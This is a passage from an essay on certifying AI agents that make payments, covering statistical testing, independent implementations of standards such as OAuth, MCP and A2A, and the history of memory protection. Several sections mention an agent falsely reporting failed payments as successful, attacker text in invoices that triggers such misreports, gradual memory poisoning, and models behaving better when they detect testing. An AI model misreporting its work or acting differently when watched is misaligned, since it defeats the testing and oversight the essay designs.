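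Mallah warns that certifying individual agents while ignoring the system gives "a false sense of security", and recommends assessing the whole system. A certifier can't do that for every combination of products. Twenty products make 190 pairs, not counting different versions or groups of three. But the certifier could certify bridges as separate products, under a rule that a bridge never passes on broader rights than it received. A buyer with an unusual combination would still have to pay to have it tested.

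### Rules about the model's own conduct

The owner may also want a rule that the agent never reports a failed payment as successful. The payment server can't enforce this rule, because the model writes the false report after the server has finished. A tester has to run the agent many times and count the false reports.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent breaks the rule in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

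(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent passes all n independent test runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred clean runs give a bound of about 3%, and a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000. The approximation is rough for very small samples. The exact bound after ten clean runs is 26%, so they can't rule out an agent that fails one time in four.

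Even a 0.1% bound may be a poor guarantee. If a vendor's agents make a million payments a day, up to 1,000 runs a day could still break the rule. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need three million clean runs.

A passed test is also weaker evidence if some runs aren't counted. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If its vendor is allowed to repeat the whole test 20 times and submit only the best result, the chance of a report with no failures rises to about 64%.

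The 3,000 runs are not always independent pieces of evidence. A laboratory might write 30 scenarios and run each 100 times. If the agent nearly always handles a given scenario the same way, the laboratory has effectively tested only 30 situations, and the upper bound on the share of situations that go wrong is 3/30, or 10%.

The calculation is not valid when there are attackers, because it assumes that the test inputs resemble those in use. For example, an odd sentence in an invoice might make the agent misreport the payment every time, but appear by chance in only one invoice in ten million. A test on 3,000 ordinary invoices would have a 0.03% chance of including that sentence, and testing more of them would hardly help. An attacker who discovered the sentence could put it in every invoice, and the agent would fail on all of them.

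Model updates cause a simpler problem. The 3,000 runs tested one model with one set of instructions and tools. When the vendor replaces the model, the new agent has no test runs, however similar the vendor believes it is to the old one. An agent that keeps a memory may change even without an update, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can alter that memory gradually. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act.

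A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in actual use. Mallah considers an evaluation of a frontier system invalid unless the testers control for this, and recommends long periods of covert observation under realistic conditions.

The most useful response is to leave fewer rules to the model. Software can show the owner the bank's own record next to the model's message, so that a false message does less harm. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends setting limits on tools and actions outside the agent's reasoning, where planted text can't override them. Sampling is still worth doing for the remaining rules if the tester repeats it after every update. Results from simulated attacks belong in a separate report that includes the attackers' methods and hours, because "no successful attack in 200 hours" can't be converted into a failure rate.

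### A correct payment to the wrong person

Mallah argues that fixed controls outside the model cannot be deceived, because they do not reason. Nobody can persuade a payment server to ignore its rules, but the server will still accept false evidence if it has the right form.

On Monday, a fraudster posing as Alice writes to the firm to say her bank account has changed, and an employee updates the list of approved accounts. On Wednesday, the owner approves a payment of 400 euros to the new account for invoice INV-17. The agent requests exactly that payment.

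| What the server compares | Result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and approval | Same account, amount and invoice | Whether the owner knew whose account it was |
| Account and approved list | Valid entry from Monday | Whether Alice asked for the change |
| Amount and company cap | 400 is below 1,000 | Whether the firm owes Alice 400 euros |
| Approval and its record of use | Current and unused | Whether the owner read it before clicking |

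The server pays the fraudster. The test suite requires this, because a server that refused a valid payment would fail the first test. An exact comparison doesn't catch the fraud, because the approval already contained the false number.

Even without a criminal involved, the software that turns the owner's request into a structured permission might choose the wrong Alice from the address book. Wu and colleagues give a similar example and say EBL-Core can detect a later change of recipient but not an error in the original choice. Evidence that counts as VALID may also be false if the person who supplied it was dishonest or misinformed.

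Asking the owner to confirm again may not help, because an owner who has accepted the new account number once has no particular reason to question it the second time.

A better defence is to require evidence from a source that the fraudster doesn't control. The firm's policy could require a record that somebody called Alice on her old telephone number before the server accepts a changed account. If one change of account in 100 were fraudulent and the call missed one fraud in 50, only one change in 5,000 would be a fraud that gets through. But if the employee takes the telephone number from the fraudster's email, the fraudster will confirm the change nearly every time. A waiting period before the first payment to a changed account would also give the real Alice time to object. Both measures delay some honest payments, and the caller can still make a mistake.

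### What a certificate could truthfully say

Wu and colleagues limit a claim of conformance to the product's declared interface and ask for different evidence about its deployment, such as a review of the architecture and an analysis of possible bypasses. A laboratory can therefore sign a statement about the server but not about the firm that installs it. An honest product certificate might read:

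> Payment server P, version 4.2, gave the required verdict and reason in all 13 tests of suite S, version 1.0, on 7 October 2026. The laboratory ran the test of simultaneous use 1,000 times, and the test bank recorded one transfer each time. These results apply to payments requested through the server's declared interface in the tested configuration. The laboratory did not examine other routes to a bank account, combinations with other products, the behavior of any model, or the truth of approvals and evidence.

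The firm needs a second document from whoever audited its installation. According to Wu and colleagues, a claim about a deployment must identify the protected effects, everything that can produce them, the places where the system validates grants, and the components and keys that the firm trusts. It must also list the routes that the firm has closed and the failures that the claim does not cover. For the small firm, the central finding could be short:

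On 7 October 2026, three credentials could move money from account X. The payment server held one and the firm's two directors held the others. The auditor found no way for the agent to read or use any of these credentials except by sending a request to the payment server. This finding does not cover later changes to the configuration.

A claim about the model would need its own wording, with the version and the source of the test cases:

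> In 3,000 independent runs on randomly selected ordinary invoices, version 7 of Model M never reported a failed payment as successful. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of this error for such invoices is 0.1%. The result does not apply to invoices written by an attacker or to other versions of the model.

Vendors will want shorter wording for their advertising. A certifier that owns a trademark can control that wording through its licence. It could allow "payment check tested, version 4.2" but forbid "safe agent", because the laboratory used a script in place of the agent.

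## What independent implementations add

A laboratory can certify one vendor's payment server without learning whether a second vendor, working from the same specification, would build one that behaves the same way. The people who wrote the specification often write the test suite too, and they carry over their unstated assumptions. A second team working only from the specification has to fill the gaps itself, and it will make some different choices.

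Suppose a specification requires that an approval stop working when the owner revokes it. Its authors tested the rule on a single computer, where revocation takes effect at once, and didn't think to set a time limit. A second team runs its service in five data centres that copy each other's records every minute. That team could believe it complies with the rule and still make a payment 50 seconds after the owner revoked the approval for it.

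One extra team finds only some of these gaps. Let *q* be the chance that a new team reads an unclear rule differently from the authors. If *k* new teams work independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

With *q* = 0.2, this is 20% for one team, 49% for three and 89% for ten. Someone also has to run a test in which the two readings give different results, or the difference will stay hidden.

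### The rules at the IETF and W3C

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has long required implementation experience for its more advanced standards. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), also known as RFC 2026, set three levels: Proposed Standard, Draft Standard and Internet Standard. To reach Draft Standard, a specification needed at least two independent and interoperable implementations from different code bases. This requirement applied to every option and feature, and authors had to remove any that lacked two such implementations.

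*Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011), or RFC 6410, merged the upper two levels. An Internet Standard now needs at least two independent, interoperating implementations with widespread deployment and successful operational experience. It must have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones, and no unused features that greatly increase complexity. The IETF also stopped requiring a formal interoperability report because it considered deployment and use enough to show interoperability. Relying on deployment is reasonable for a message format, because users notice failed connections, but deployment is weaker evidence that a payment check works, since the check may run for years before anyone sends it a forged approval.

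Neither version requires this for a Proposed Standard, the entry level, and many widely used internet protocols never move beyond that level. An agent specification could therefore become an IETF Proposed Standard before a second team had built it.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) asks for "adequate implementation experience" before a specification becomes a Recommendation, its name for a finished standard. Under its Process Document, W3C considers whether each feature has been implemented, whether independent implementations interoperate, and whether anyone other than the specification's authors has built one. The document sets no fixed number of implementations, but working groups commonly aim for two of every feature. WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in browsers, went through this process.

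### Different teams and shared code

An implementation is independent if a different team writes it from the specification, without sharing the code that decides the tested behaviour. Two products can therefore be independent in one test but not in another. Two payment servers may share a library for network connections and still be independent in a test of the Friday deadline. If they share the library that converts Berlin time to UTC, their agreement on the deadline is poor evidence that the specification is clear.

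A common toolkit raises the same problem on a larger scale. According to *A2A Protocol Compliance*, the agent framework fast-agent bases its A2A support on the A2A project's own server and client code. If fast-agent successfully exchanges tasks with another product that uses the same code, the developers have tested their own additions but learned little about the A2A specification. The *a2a elixir* project is more likely to be independent, because it implements A2A in Elixir, for which the A2A project has no library. It would still fail the definition if its developers had translated the official code line by line instead of working from the specification.

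Programs written by AI models may be less independent than they appear. Two companies might give the same specification to the same model and receive two programs that share no code. But if the specification doesn't state when Friday begins, both programs may well use midnight UTC. By the formula above, ten such programs could be little more likely to expose the gap than one. The model may also have been trained on the specification authors' published code, in which case its programs aren't based on the document alone.

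For AI-written code, the definition should therefore also require separate people to settle the points that the specification leaves open and record how they did so. Using different models may help, although they could have learned the same habits from the same public code. A list of the questions each team had to answer would be better evidence of independence than a comparison of their files.

### Twenty-seven programs with some of the same faults

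Separate human teams also make the same mistakes. A common idea in safety engineering is that if several teams write the same program and a computer takes a majority vote of the results, a fault in one version shouldn't matter. The calculation behind this idea assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

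For an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

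Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults came from difficult geometry, such as comparing two angles by their cosines. In exact arithmetic, this is equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, but it can give a different answer when the computer rounds.

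The experiment shows that agreement between implementations is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Two payment servers might both assume that every day has 24 hours. On Sunday 25 October 2026, when clocks in Berlin go back, both would end the day an hour early and refuse a valid payment at 23:30. Comparing the two servers wouldn't reveal the mistake, so a test suite still needs expected answers that someone has worked out separately.

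The experiment is much less informative about unclear specifications. The researchers used a specification that had already been through an earlier experiment, and the students could ask questions about it. This removed many of the gaps that a second team would normally find. The experiment therefore doesn't undermine the IETF's rule. Even if agreement between two implementations proves little, a disagreement shows that at least one team has made a mistake or that the text permits both results.

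### OAuth 2.0 and the meaning of a permission

Two products can exchange messages perfectly but apply different rules about what the messages permit. One example is OAuth 2.0, which is widely used to give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The user usually logs in at an authorization server, which gives the application a token to present each time it accesses the account.

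*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (RFC 6749; Hardt, 2012) warned that it was "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations". It had many optional parts and left others undefined, such as how an application registers with a server or finds out what the server supports, so developers had to configure each application for each server by hand. The IETF published it as a Proposed Standard, the level that doesn't require two implementations.

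The specification also left permissions open. An application can ask for a "scope", but each authorization server defines its own scope strings. One bank might use "payments" for permission to send money and another for permission to view past payments. The same request would be valid at both banks, and both might return a correctly formatted token.

Later documents narrowed the choices. The IETF standardised a way for applications to register in 2015 and a way for servers to publish their capabilities in 2018. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) required servers to use character-by-character comparison for the web address to which a user returns after login, except for port numbers on the user's own computer. It also prohibited the option of having users give their passwords directly to the application. The OpenID Foundation wrote stricter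 profiles (documents that restrict the options in another specification) for banking and similar uses, and tests for those profiles.

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) came closer to handling Alice's invoice. It lets an application request permission for a particular payment, with the amount, currency and payee's account in separate fields. But whoever defines a type of request still decides what its fields mean, so two banks need the same definition as well as the same format.

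The 2025 security rules came 13 years after the OAuth 2.0 framework, which lacks features that agents need. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) surveyed identity standards in *AI Identity* and found that OAuth 2.0 handles one step of delegation well but has no adequate way to pass rights through a chain of agents, and no mapping from scopes to what an agent can do. They also found that vendors of identity products for agents use incompatible credential formats, sources of trust and delegation rules.

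OAuth began as a loose specification and became much more precise after wide adoption, which is encouraging for groups that want an agent standard. Its history gives less support for leaving payment rules vague and fixing them later. While OAuth was still loose, a developer who found a mismatch could configure the application for one more server, but a firm that finds a mismatch in a payment approval may already have paid the wrong person.

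### Vendor A approves and vendor B pays

Suppose the small firm uses vendor A's product to approve Alice's payment and vendor B's to carry it out. A's product signs the owner's approval to pay 400 euros before Friday and sends it to B's, which checks the signature. Both products could work as their developers intended and still interpret the approval differently.

| Term | What A means | How B might read it | Possible result |
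|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | The account number in the approval | The account stored under Alice's name | B pays an old account |
| Amount | Alice receives 400 euros | The firm spends 400 euros, including the fee | Alice receives 398 euros |
| Time | The money leaves before Friday | The request arrives before Friday | B pays on Friday morning |
| Policy version | The policy in force at approval | The policy in force at payment | B applies a different cap |
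| Revocation | The approval ends when the owner clicks | It ends when B next downloads a list | B pays after the owner has cancelled |
| Delegation | Only B may use the approval | B may pass it to another agent | A company unknown to the owner pays |

EBL-Core, the boundary specification by Wu and colleagues, settles several of these points. Under its rules, a grant covers one exact payment and becomes void when the firm's highest or local policy changes. Two vendors could easily implement these rules the same way, provided B can obtain the firm's current policies.

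Revocation is harder with two vendors because EBL-Core relies on a single authoritative record of each grant. If A holds the record, B can't pay when A's service is down. If B holds it, A must send each cancellation to B, and the owner needs to know whether it has arrived. EBL-Core leaves the technical mechanism to implementers, so the two vendors would have to agree on who keeps the record and how the other reaches it.

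*Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)* (Vandoulas, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, also includes a message for this kind of payment. In its example, an agent requests a payment of 50 euros. The message allows one use within five minutes and has fields for a revocation reference and a chain of delegated rights. If the action is high-risk, the system that executes the payment must check for revocation immediately beforehand. Delegated rights must be a strict subset of the original ones.

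The example also leaves the kind of gaps a second team would find. It names one account, "acct:merchant-123", but has no field for whether that account pays or receives the money. The policy's fingerprint appears in the receipt after execution, not in the request, and the agent's software is advised, but not required, to check it. If a request arrives twice, the executor must not pay again, but it may return the first receipt, a link to that receipt or an error. A program that expects the receipt may treat the error as a failed payment.

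Vandoulas also requires the software that validates a request and the software that executes it to share identical parsing and validation logic, because attackers can exploit differences between them. A and B could meet that requirement by using the same library. This may be the best engineering choice for two companies that want to work together next month, because their products would agree on many details without waiting for a committee to specify them.

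If both vendors used the same library, a fault in it would affect both. A third vendor that couldn't use the library would have to copy its behaviour, including undocumented behaviour. Whoever maintained the library would in practice decide what an approval means. To produce a standard that competitors can implement separately, vendors need at least one separate implementation to test the specification's text, even if their products share a library.

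### Who passes the MCP tests

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's guidelines, a change needs one reference implementation, not two, before the maintainers finalise it. If the change affects observable behaviour, it also needs a conformance test. The official libraries don't have to implement the change first.

Under a separate Model Context Protocol rule, a proposal's sponsor has to check that every MUST and SHOULD in it has either a test or a written reason for having none. The reference implementation isn't enough because it shows only "one valid interpretation", and tests sometimes reveal that two supposedly compliant libraries disagree. A failed test of a SHOULD produces a warning. If a test contradicts the specification, the developers have to correct the test.

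These tests cover behaviour that another program can observe, mainly in messages and connections. The rule exempts advice on improving an implementation's internal security and lets authors omit requirements about what a client shows its user. So if MCP required a server to refuse Alice's payment, a test could detect the refusal, but it couldn't detect whether the owner saw the account number before approving the payment.

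One of the tests does examine meaning. After a login, a client receives the name of the server that handled it and must compare that name with the one on record. The test sends a name that would match only if the client first standardized the format of the web address, and the client must reject it. Without this test, two libraries could handle ordinary logins identically but disagree about which server to trust. The Model Context Protocol (2026) developers added the test in May 2026 but left out two related rules for authorization servers because the suite couldn't yet run the necessary login procedure against those servers.

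The official libraries fall into three tiers, which Harper and Weinberger proposed in *SDKs Tiering System* (2025) because users couldn't easily tell which features each library supported. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires libraries to pass 100% of tests for Tier 1 and 80% for Tier 2, while Tier 3 has no minimum. Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* lists TypeScript, Python, C#, Go and Rust in Tier 1, Java and Ruby in Tier 2, and Swift, PHP and Kotlin in Tier 3. The tiers also depend on maintenance, such as how quickly developers fix serious faults, so Ruby is in Tier 2 despite passing every test.

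A library can score 100% without passing every test. The calculation excludes tests that are pending or skipped, and those that an implementer has successfully marked as disputed, until someone resolves the dispute. Excluding disputed tests is fair to a library whose developers have followed a defensible reading of the text. But these tests are often the ones most likely to expose an unclear rule, so a library can have a perfect score while people still disagree about what the specification means.

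The Java library's *VALIDATION RESULTS* list faults in a client, which reconnects immediately after losing a connection, ignores the delay the server requested, and doesn't report the last event it received. During a payment, these faults could affect whether the software learns that the first attempt succeeded.

The ten libraries are in different languages, so they probably share little code, but a Model Context Protocol (MCP) working group brings their maintainers together to compare experience and report ambiguities to the people who control the specification. This is a good way to improve the text, but it also means that a maintainer can ask a colleague what a sentence means, which an outside vendor may not be able to do. Outside implementations are therefore a useful comparison. For example, the developers of Plain, a web framework, run the MCP suite against their own server and list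 the checks it doesn't yet pass.

### Who passes the A2A tests

The A2A project has an official compatibility kit and a newer kit for testing its libraries together. The official kit, *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*, covers version 0.3.0 of the specification and separates mandatory tests from optional ones. It chooses tests partly based on the agent card, a file in which an agent's operator lists its abilities and connection details. Developers can also use the kit to test outside implementations, and the Elixir project runs it against a live server.

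The newer kit, A2A Project's *ITK* (2026), checks whether different libraries and versions are compatible. This matters because A2A changed its messages in version 1.0. According to Ghumare, a task state once written as "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", so an old program may not recognise it. The specification also offers three ways to send the same operation and requires them to be functionally equivalent. The project has libraries in six languages, but the JavaScript library did not reach general availability for version 1.0 until July 2026, four months after the specification was final.

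Results from the wider market are poor so far. API Evangelist (2026) looked for agent cards on 22,341 web hosts belonging to companies and projects in an API catalogue. 20,185 hosts answered, and 65 providers served a card. Only ten cards passed every structural check for version 1.0.0, and another 14 came close, typically missing a less important field. Version 1.0 was about four months old, so some of the other cards may have been correct for an earlier version. The checks covered only the cards' structure, so passing them doesn't show that the agents handle tasks alike.

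An agent can pass all the A2A tests without any rule about Alice's payment. Otsuka and colleagues found gaps in how A2A handles token lifetime, token scope and user consent, and the protocol leaves authorization decisions to other systems. The tests can improve the exchange of tasks between vendors, but a specification of boundary rules would need its own tests.

### The evidence for boundary rules

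The evidence from EBL-Core is much thinner than the evidence for message formats. The two programs that disagreed about an empty payee field came from one team and share the code that puts a payment into standard form and computes its fingerprint. If that code treated two different account numbers as equal, both programs could approve the same wrong payment.

Wu and colleagues don't claim that the two programs were developed independently, so agreement between them doesn't show whether separate teams' products would work together. EBL-Core's highest conformance level calls for evaluation across different runtimes or different implementations. A vendor might therefore meet this condition by running essentially the same code in two environments, without ever giving the document to another team.

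AIDP offers less evidence. Vandoulas outlines a conformance suite with entries such as "Reject capability amplification" and "Detect duplicate envelope_id". These are sensible things to test, but the entries don't give complete inputs and expected answers, so two vendors could write different tests under the same heading and both claim to have passed.

A direct test of EBL-Core would be fairly easy to arrange. Two teams with no connection to its authors could each build the transfer profile from the document and its schemas, without looking at the existing code. Each team would write down its own answer to every unclear point before asking the authors for help. Both teams would then run the existing test vectors and add some of their own.

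After that, A would issue grants for B to redeem, and B would issue grants for A. Wu and colleagues already list much of what the testers should compare, including decisions, reasons, rejected inputs and the final state of each grant. The testers could add cases based on the two-vendor table, such as an owner cancelling an approval at A while B is about to pay. Agreement on every case at the first attempt would be good evidence that competitors could implement the specification separately. Any disagreements would show which sentences to rewrite before anyone used the specification to move money.

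## How memory protection was adopted

On an ordinary laptop, a faulty text editor cannot overwrite the memory of a payment program running at the same time, because the processor checks every memory access and blocks forbidden ones. Competing makers of chips and operating systems have all built this check into their products, and backers of an agent standard want competing agent vendors to adopt it just as widely. Memory protection took the computer industry about forty years to adopt, and shared specifications played only a small part.

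### A forbidden write, step by step

A program refers to a place in memory by a number, called its address. On the Intel 80386 processor of 1985, the operating system manages memory in pages of 4,096 bytes and keeps a page table for each program. Each entry links one of the program's pages to a page of physical memory and sets whether the program may write to it. The 80386's successors work in much the same way.

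Two programs can therefore use the same address for different places. Suppose the payment program keeps Alice's account number in physical page 97. No entry in the editor's table leads to page 97, so the editor has no address for it. A bug can still make the editor try an address outside its own memory:

1. The editor tries to store a number at address 40,970.
2. The processor divides the address by 4,096 and gets page 10, with 10 bytes left over.
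3. It looks up page 10 in the editor's table and finds no valid entry.
4. It cancels the write, switches to a privileged mode and passes control to the operating system.
5. The operating system checks for an innocent explanation, such as a page that it has moved to disk to save memory.
6. There is none, so the operating system ends the editor. The payment program carries on.

In symbols, if program *p* tries to write to address *v*, then

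the write takes effect ⇒ *p*'s table has an entry for page ⌊*v* / 4,096⌋ that permits writing.

The editor can't give itself a new entry, because only the operating system can write to the memory that holds the tables. The arrangement meets the first two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, since programs can neither bypass the check nor tamper with it. It only partly meets the third, because the check is small but a modern operating system, which fills in the tables, has millions of lines of code.

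The check would be slow if the processor had to read the table from memory each time. On the 80386 that would mean two extra reads for every access, so the chip keeps the 32 most recently used entries in a small cache. Intel estimated in its data sheet that the cache would contain the right entry about 98 percent of the time. At that rate, the processor makes an average of 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 extra reads per access. Compatibility with old programs was a much bigger obstacle than speed.

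### Shared computers had it first

Memory protection became important when several people began using one computer at the same time. MIT first demonstrated its time-sharing system CTSS in 1961, and soon ran it on an IBM machine with extra hardware that kept users' programs from overwriting the system. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, could give each block of 2,048 bytes a four-bit key, and a program could write to the block only if its own key matched. This protection was an optional extra on some models.

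Multics, an operating system that MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began developing in the mid-1960s, went further. MIT opened it to users in 1969. Multics divided memory into segments, each with its own permissions to read, write or execute. It also arranged programs in "rings" of decreasing privilege, so a program in an outer ring couldn't alter the core of the system.

In these cases the organisation that chose the computer also suffered when it crashed. If a university had bought a shared machine without protection, dozens of people would have lost their work because of one student's mistake. In terms of the payment-check game, the buyer bore most of the loss and outsiders bore little, so the buyer had good reason to pay for the check.

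### Chips with protection that most software ignored

The IBM PC of 1981 had one user and normally ran one program at a time. Its Intel processor had no memory protection, and programs for its operating system, MS-DOS, freely wrote to the screen's memory and to the system's own data.

Intel added memory protection with the 80286 in 1982. The chip had segments with permissions and four levels of privilege, much like the rings of Multics. But it started up in a mode without these checks, for compatibility with older chips, and MS-DOS stayed in that mode. Many existing programs calculated addresses in ways that protected mode did not allow. An operating system that switched to protected mode could return to the old mode only by resetting the processor. In 1987, IBM and Microsoft released OS/2, an operating system that used protected mode. It could run only one MS-DOS program at a time, and most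 PC owners stayed with MS-DOS.

Intel's 80386 removed much of the conflict. It added paging and a new mode in which an operating system could run several old programs, each as if it had an older processor to itself.

Makers of compatible chips then had to copy Intel's design, including its page checks. AMD began selling its version of the 80386 in 1991. Operating systems also use these checks to load pages from disk. When a program needs a page that is on disk, the missing entry triggers a fault and the operating system fetches the page. A chip without the checks could not have run such a system, so AMD's customers would have noticed at once if it had left them out. Intel's manuals therefore became a de facto standard, and makers of compatible chips had to include memory protection because it relied on the same checks as loading pages from disk.

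### Windows NT and Windows 95

In the mid-1990s, Microsoft sold two versions of Windows that ran on the same chips but protected memory to different degrees. Windows NT, released in July 1993 for businesses, gave each modern program its own memory and kept all programs out of the system's memory. Windows 95, released in August 1995 mainly for homes and small offices, also gave modern programs separate memory. But programs still shared a large region that included parts of Windows itself, and a faulty program could write to much of it. Older programs all ran in one shared memory space. A bug in one program could therefore freeze a whole Windows 95 computer.

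Microsoft accepted weaker memory protection in Windows 95 to run old programs and drivers on cheap machines. Windows 95 needed at least 4 megabytes of memory, while the first Windows NT needed 12. NT also blocked many MS-DOS games and other programs that controlled the hardware directly. Even in NT, Microsoft traded some protection for speed. In version 4.0 (1996), it moved the code that draws windows and graphics into the privileged core of the system, where a fault could crash the machine.

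Home users got NT's protection when Windows XP replaced both product lines in October 2001, 19 years after the 80286.

A cross-vendor specification had some influence on Windows NT. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Even the lower ratings required a system to protect its own code and data from tampering by other programs, and some government buyers insisted on a rating. Microsoft designed NT with the C2 rating in mind and obtained it for version 3.5 in 1995. But NT would probably have had memory protection anyway, because its chief designer, David Cutler, had earlier led work on DEC's VMS, which had protected memory since the 1970s. The Orange Book had no visible effect on Windows 95, whose buyers didn't ask for a rating.

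POSIX, a 1988 standard for the interface between programs and Unix-like systems, had even less to do with the adoption of memory protection. Most Unix systems already protected memory by then. POSIX describes separate processes and a signal for invalid memory references, but its purpose was to let programmers move code between systems.

### Mac OS X

Apple had an even harder time with old programs. The first Macintosh, in 1984, had no hardware for memory protection. Later models did, but Apple could not switch it on without breaking existing programs, which read and changed the operating system's data directly. Apple spent years on a successor to that operating system, called Copland, and cancelled it in 1996. At the end of that year it agreed to buy NeXT, a company whose operating system already protected memory.

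Apple first planned to have developers rewrite their programs for NeXT's system. Large developers, including Adobe and Microsoft, were reluctant, and a Macintosh without their programs would have been hard to sell. So in 1998 Apple announced Carbon, a version of the old programming interface without the parts that conflicted with memory protection. Developers could adapt their programs to Carbon with much less work than rewriting them.

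Apple released Mac OS X in March 2001. It ran unmodified old programs together in one compartment, called Classic, where they could still crash one another but not the rest of the system. Apple dropped Classic in the 2007 release.

### Did the platform makers impose it?

These events mostly support the idea that makers of chips and operating systems imposed memory protection on application writers. No committee of application vendors had agreed to it, and a company that sold a program for Windows XP or Mac OS X could not opt out. If a program wrote outside its own memory, the system stopped it, and the customer saw it fail.

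Chipmakers had little power to impose memory protection by themselves. Intel offered it in 1982, but MS-DOS did not use it. The decision was up to Microsoft and Apple, and application writers could delay it for years because customers wanted their existing programs to work. Both companies succeeded only after finding a way to run most of those programs on the protected system. They also had a commercial reason to persist, because customers whose computers froze tended to blame Windows or the Macintosh, no matter which program had caused the fault.

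### Errors inside one program

Isolation between programs does not make any single program safe. Suppose the payment program is written in C and reserves addresses 1,000 to 1,015 for a payment reference, with the account number stored from address 1,016. C does not automatically check the reference's length. If someone sends a 20-character reference, the last four characters overwrite the start of the account number. The page table allows this because the program is writing to its own page.

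Memory safety means that a program cannot misuse its own memory. Spatial safety prevents it from writing past the end of a reserved area, and temporal safety prevents it from using an area after it has given that area up and put something else there. An attacker who exploits either kind of error in the payment program may be able to run their own code inside it. Isolation would still keep the attacker out of the text editor, but the attacker would have the payment program's rights to the bank account.

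### The case for a common vocabulary

Computer makers have not solved this second problem. Robert Watson of the University of Cambridge and 20 co-authors from universities and industry addressed it in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2025. They write that memory-safety errors have made up about two thirds of critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser for more than twenty years. Most come from several billion lines of existing C and C++ code. In the extended version, they cite an industry estimate that rewriting code costs about 1,000 dollars a line, or a trillion dollars for a billion lines.

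Vendors have mostly responded by making the errors harder to exploit. For example, an operating system can place the parts of a program at random addresses, so that an attacker has to guess where they are. An attacker who learns one address may get around this. Watson and colleagues reserve the term "strong memory safety" for methods that block a broad range of errors every time, without relying on secrets. They consider four kinds mature enough for practical use: memory-safe languages, mathematical proof, hardware that checks accesses within a program, and dividing software into compartments. The last includes isolating whole programs, which limits the harm from an error without preventing it.

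A government might want all network equipment shipped after 2034 to have strong memory safety, while leaving each vendor free to choose the method. Watson and colleagues argue that a buyer can't write such a requirement into a contract, and an auditor can't check it, because there is no shared vocabulary for it. They want a standard that defines the terms without favouring a technology, sets several levels of assurance and explains how to assess a product that combines methods. They consider this an essential step towards universal adoption.

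They also suggest that slow adoption may be a market failure, with much the same incentives as in the payment-check game. Vendors may have to take engineers away from features that customers ask for, and customers can't easily tell which products are safer. Page protection is a poor precedent here because a frozen computer annoys its owner at once, while a memory-safety error may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it.

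The argument has a gap because slow adoption can also be sensible. If rewriting a line of code costs $1,000, society may be better off leaving much of the old code alone. Watson and colleagues leave a detailed analysis of the market failure out of their article and don't compare total costs with total benefits.

Some companies have also made progress without a standard. The extended version reports that Google added checks for spatial errors to a standard C++ library used throughout its services, with a slowdown of less than 1 percent. On Android, the share of reported vulnerabilities that involve memory safety fell from 76 to 24 percent as Google moved new code to memory-safe languages. But Google controls Android and can afford the engineers for this work. Watson and colleagues doubt that companies outside the leading group follow even the current best practice, and a common vocabulary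 would be most useful to those companies' customers.

### A timetable to 2047

Watson and colleagues offer a possible timetable, shown here with separate columns for security-critical systems, such as those in defence and national infrastructure, and for ordinary products from well-funded companies.

| Period | Security-critical systems | Ordinary products |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2027 | Leading companies use strong methods in some new designs | Leading companies spread the weaker measures |
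| 2028–2037 | Nearly all newly deployed systems are memory-safe by the end of the period | More new products have partial or complete strong protection |
| 2038–2047 | Unsafe systems disappear, apart from a few old devices | Nearly all newly deployed systems are memory-safe |

Watson and colleagues expect insurers to start rewarding memory safety, and regulators to start requiring it in new devices, towards the end of the middle period. In the extended version, they acknowledge a circular problem: regulators can reasonably require a technology only once it is widely available, but vendors will make it widely available only if they expect regulators or large customers to require it. They propose to break the circle by announcing stricter requirements many years ahead. The timetable is a guess because it depends on such decisions, though the 19 years between the 80286 and Windows XP suggest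 that two decades is not unreasonably long.

### Memory safety in hardware

The authors have a stake in one of the remedies, CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. Several of them developed it, and some work for companies that build products with it.

CHERI replaces a plain address with a capability, which combines the address with the limits of the area that the program may use and a list of permissions. RISC-V International (2024), in its draft specification, requires the processor to check every byte of every access. An access to address *A* is within the limits only if

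base ≤ *A* < top.

The payment reference has a base of 1,000 and a top of 1,016. When the seventeenth character arrives, the program tries to write it to address 1,016. The processor raises an exception and the account number stays intact, whereas the page table would have allowed the write.

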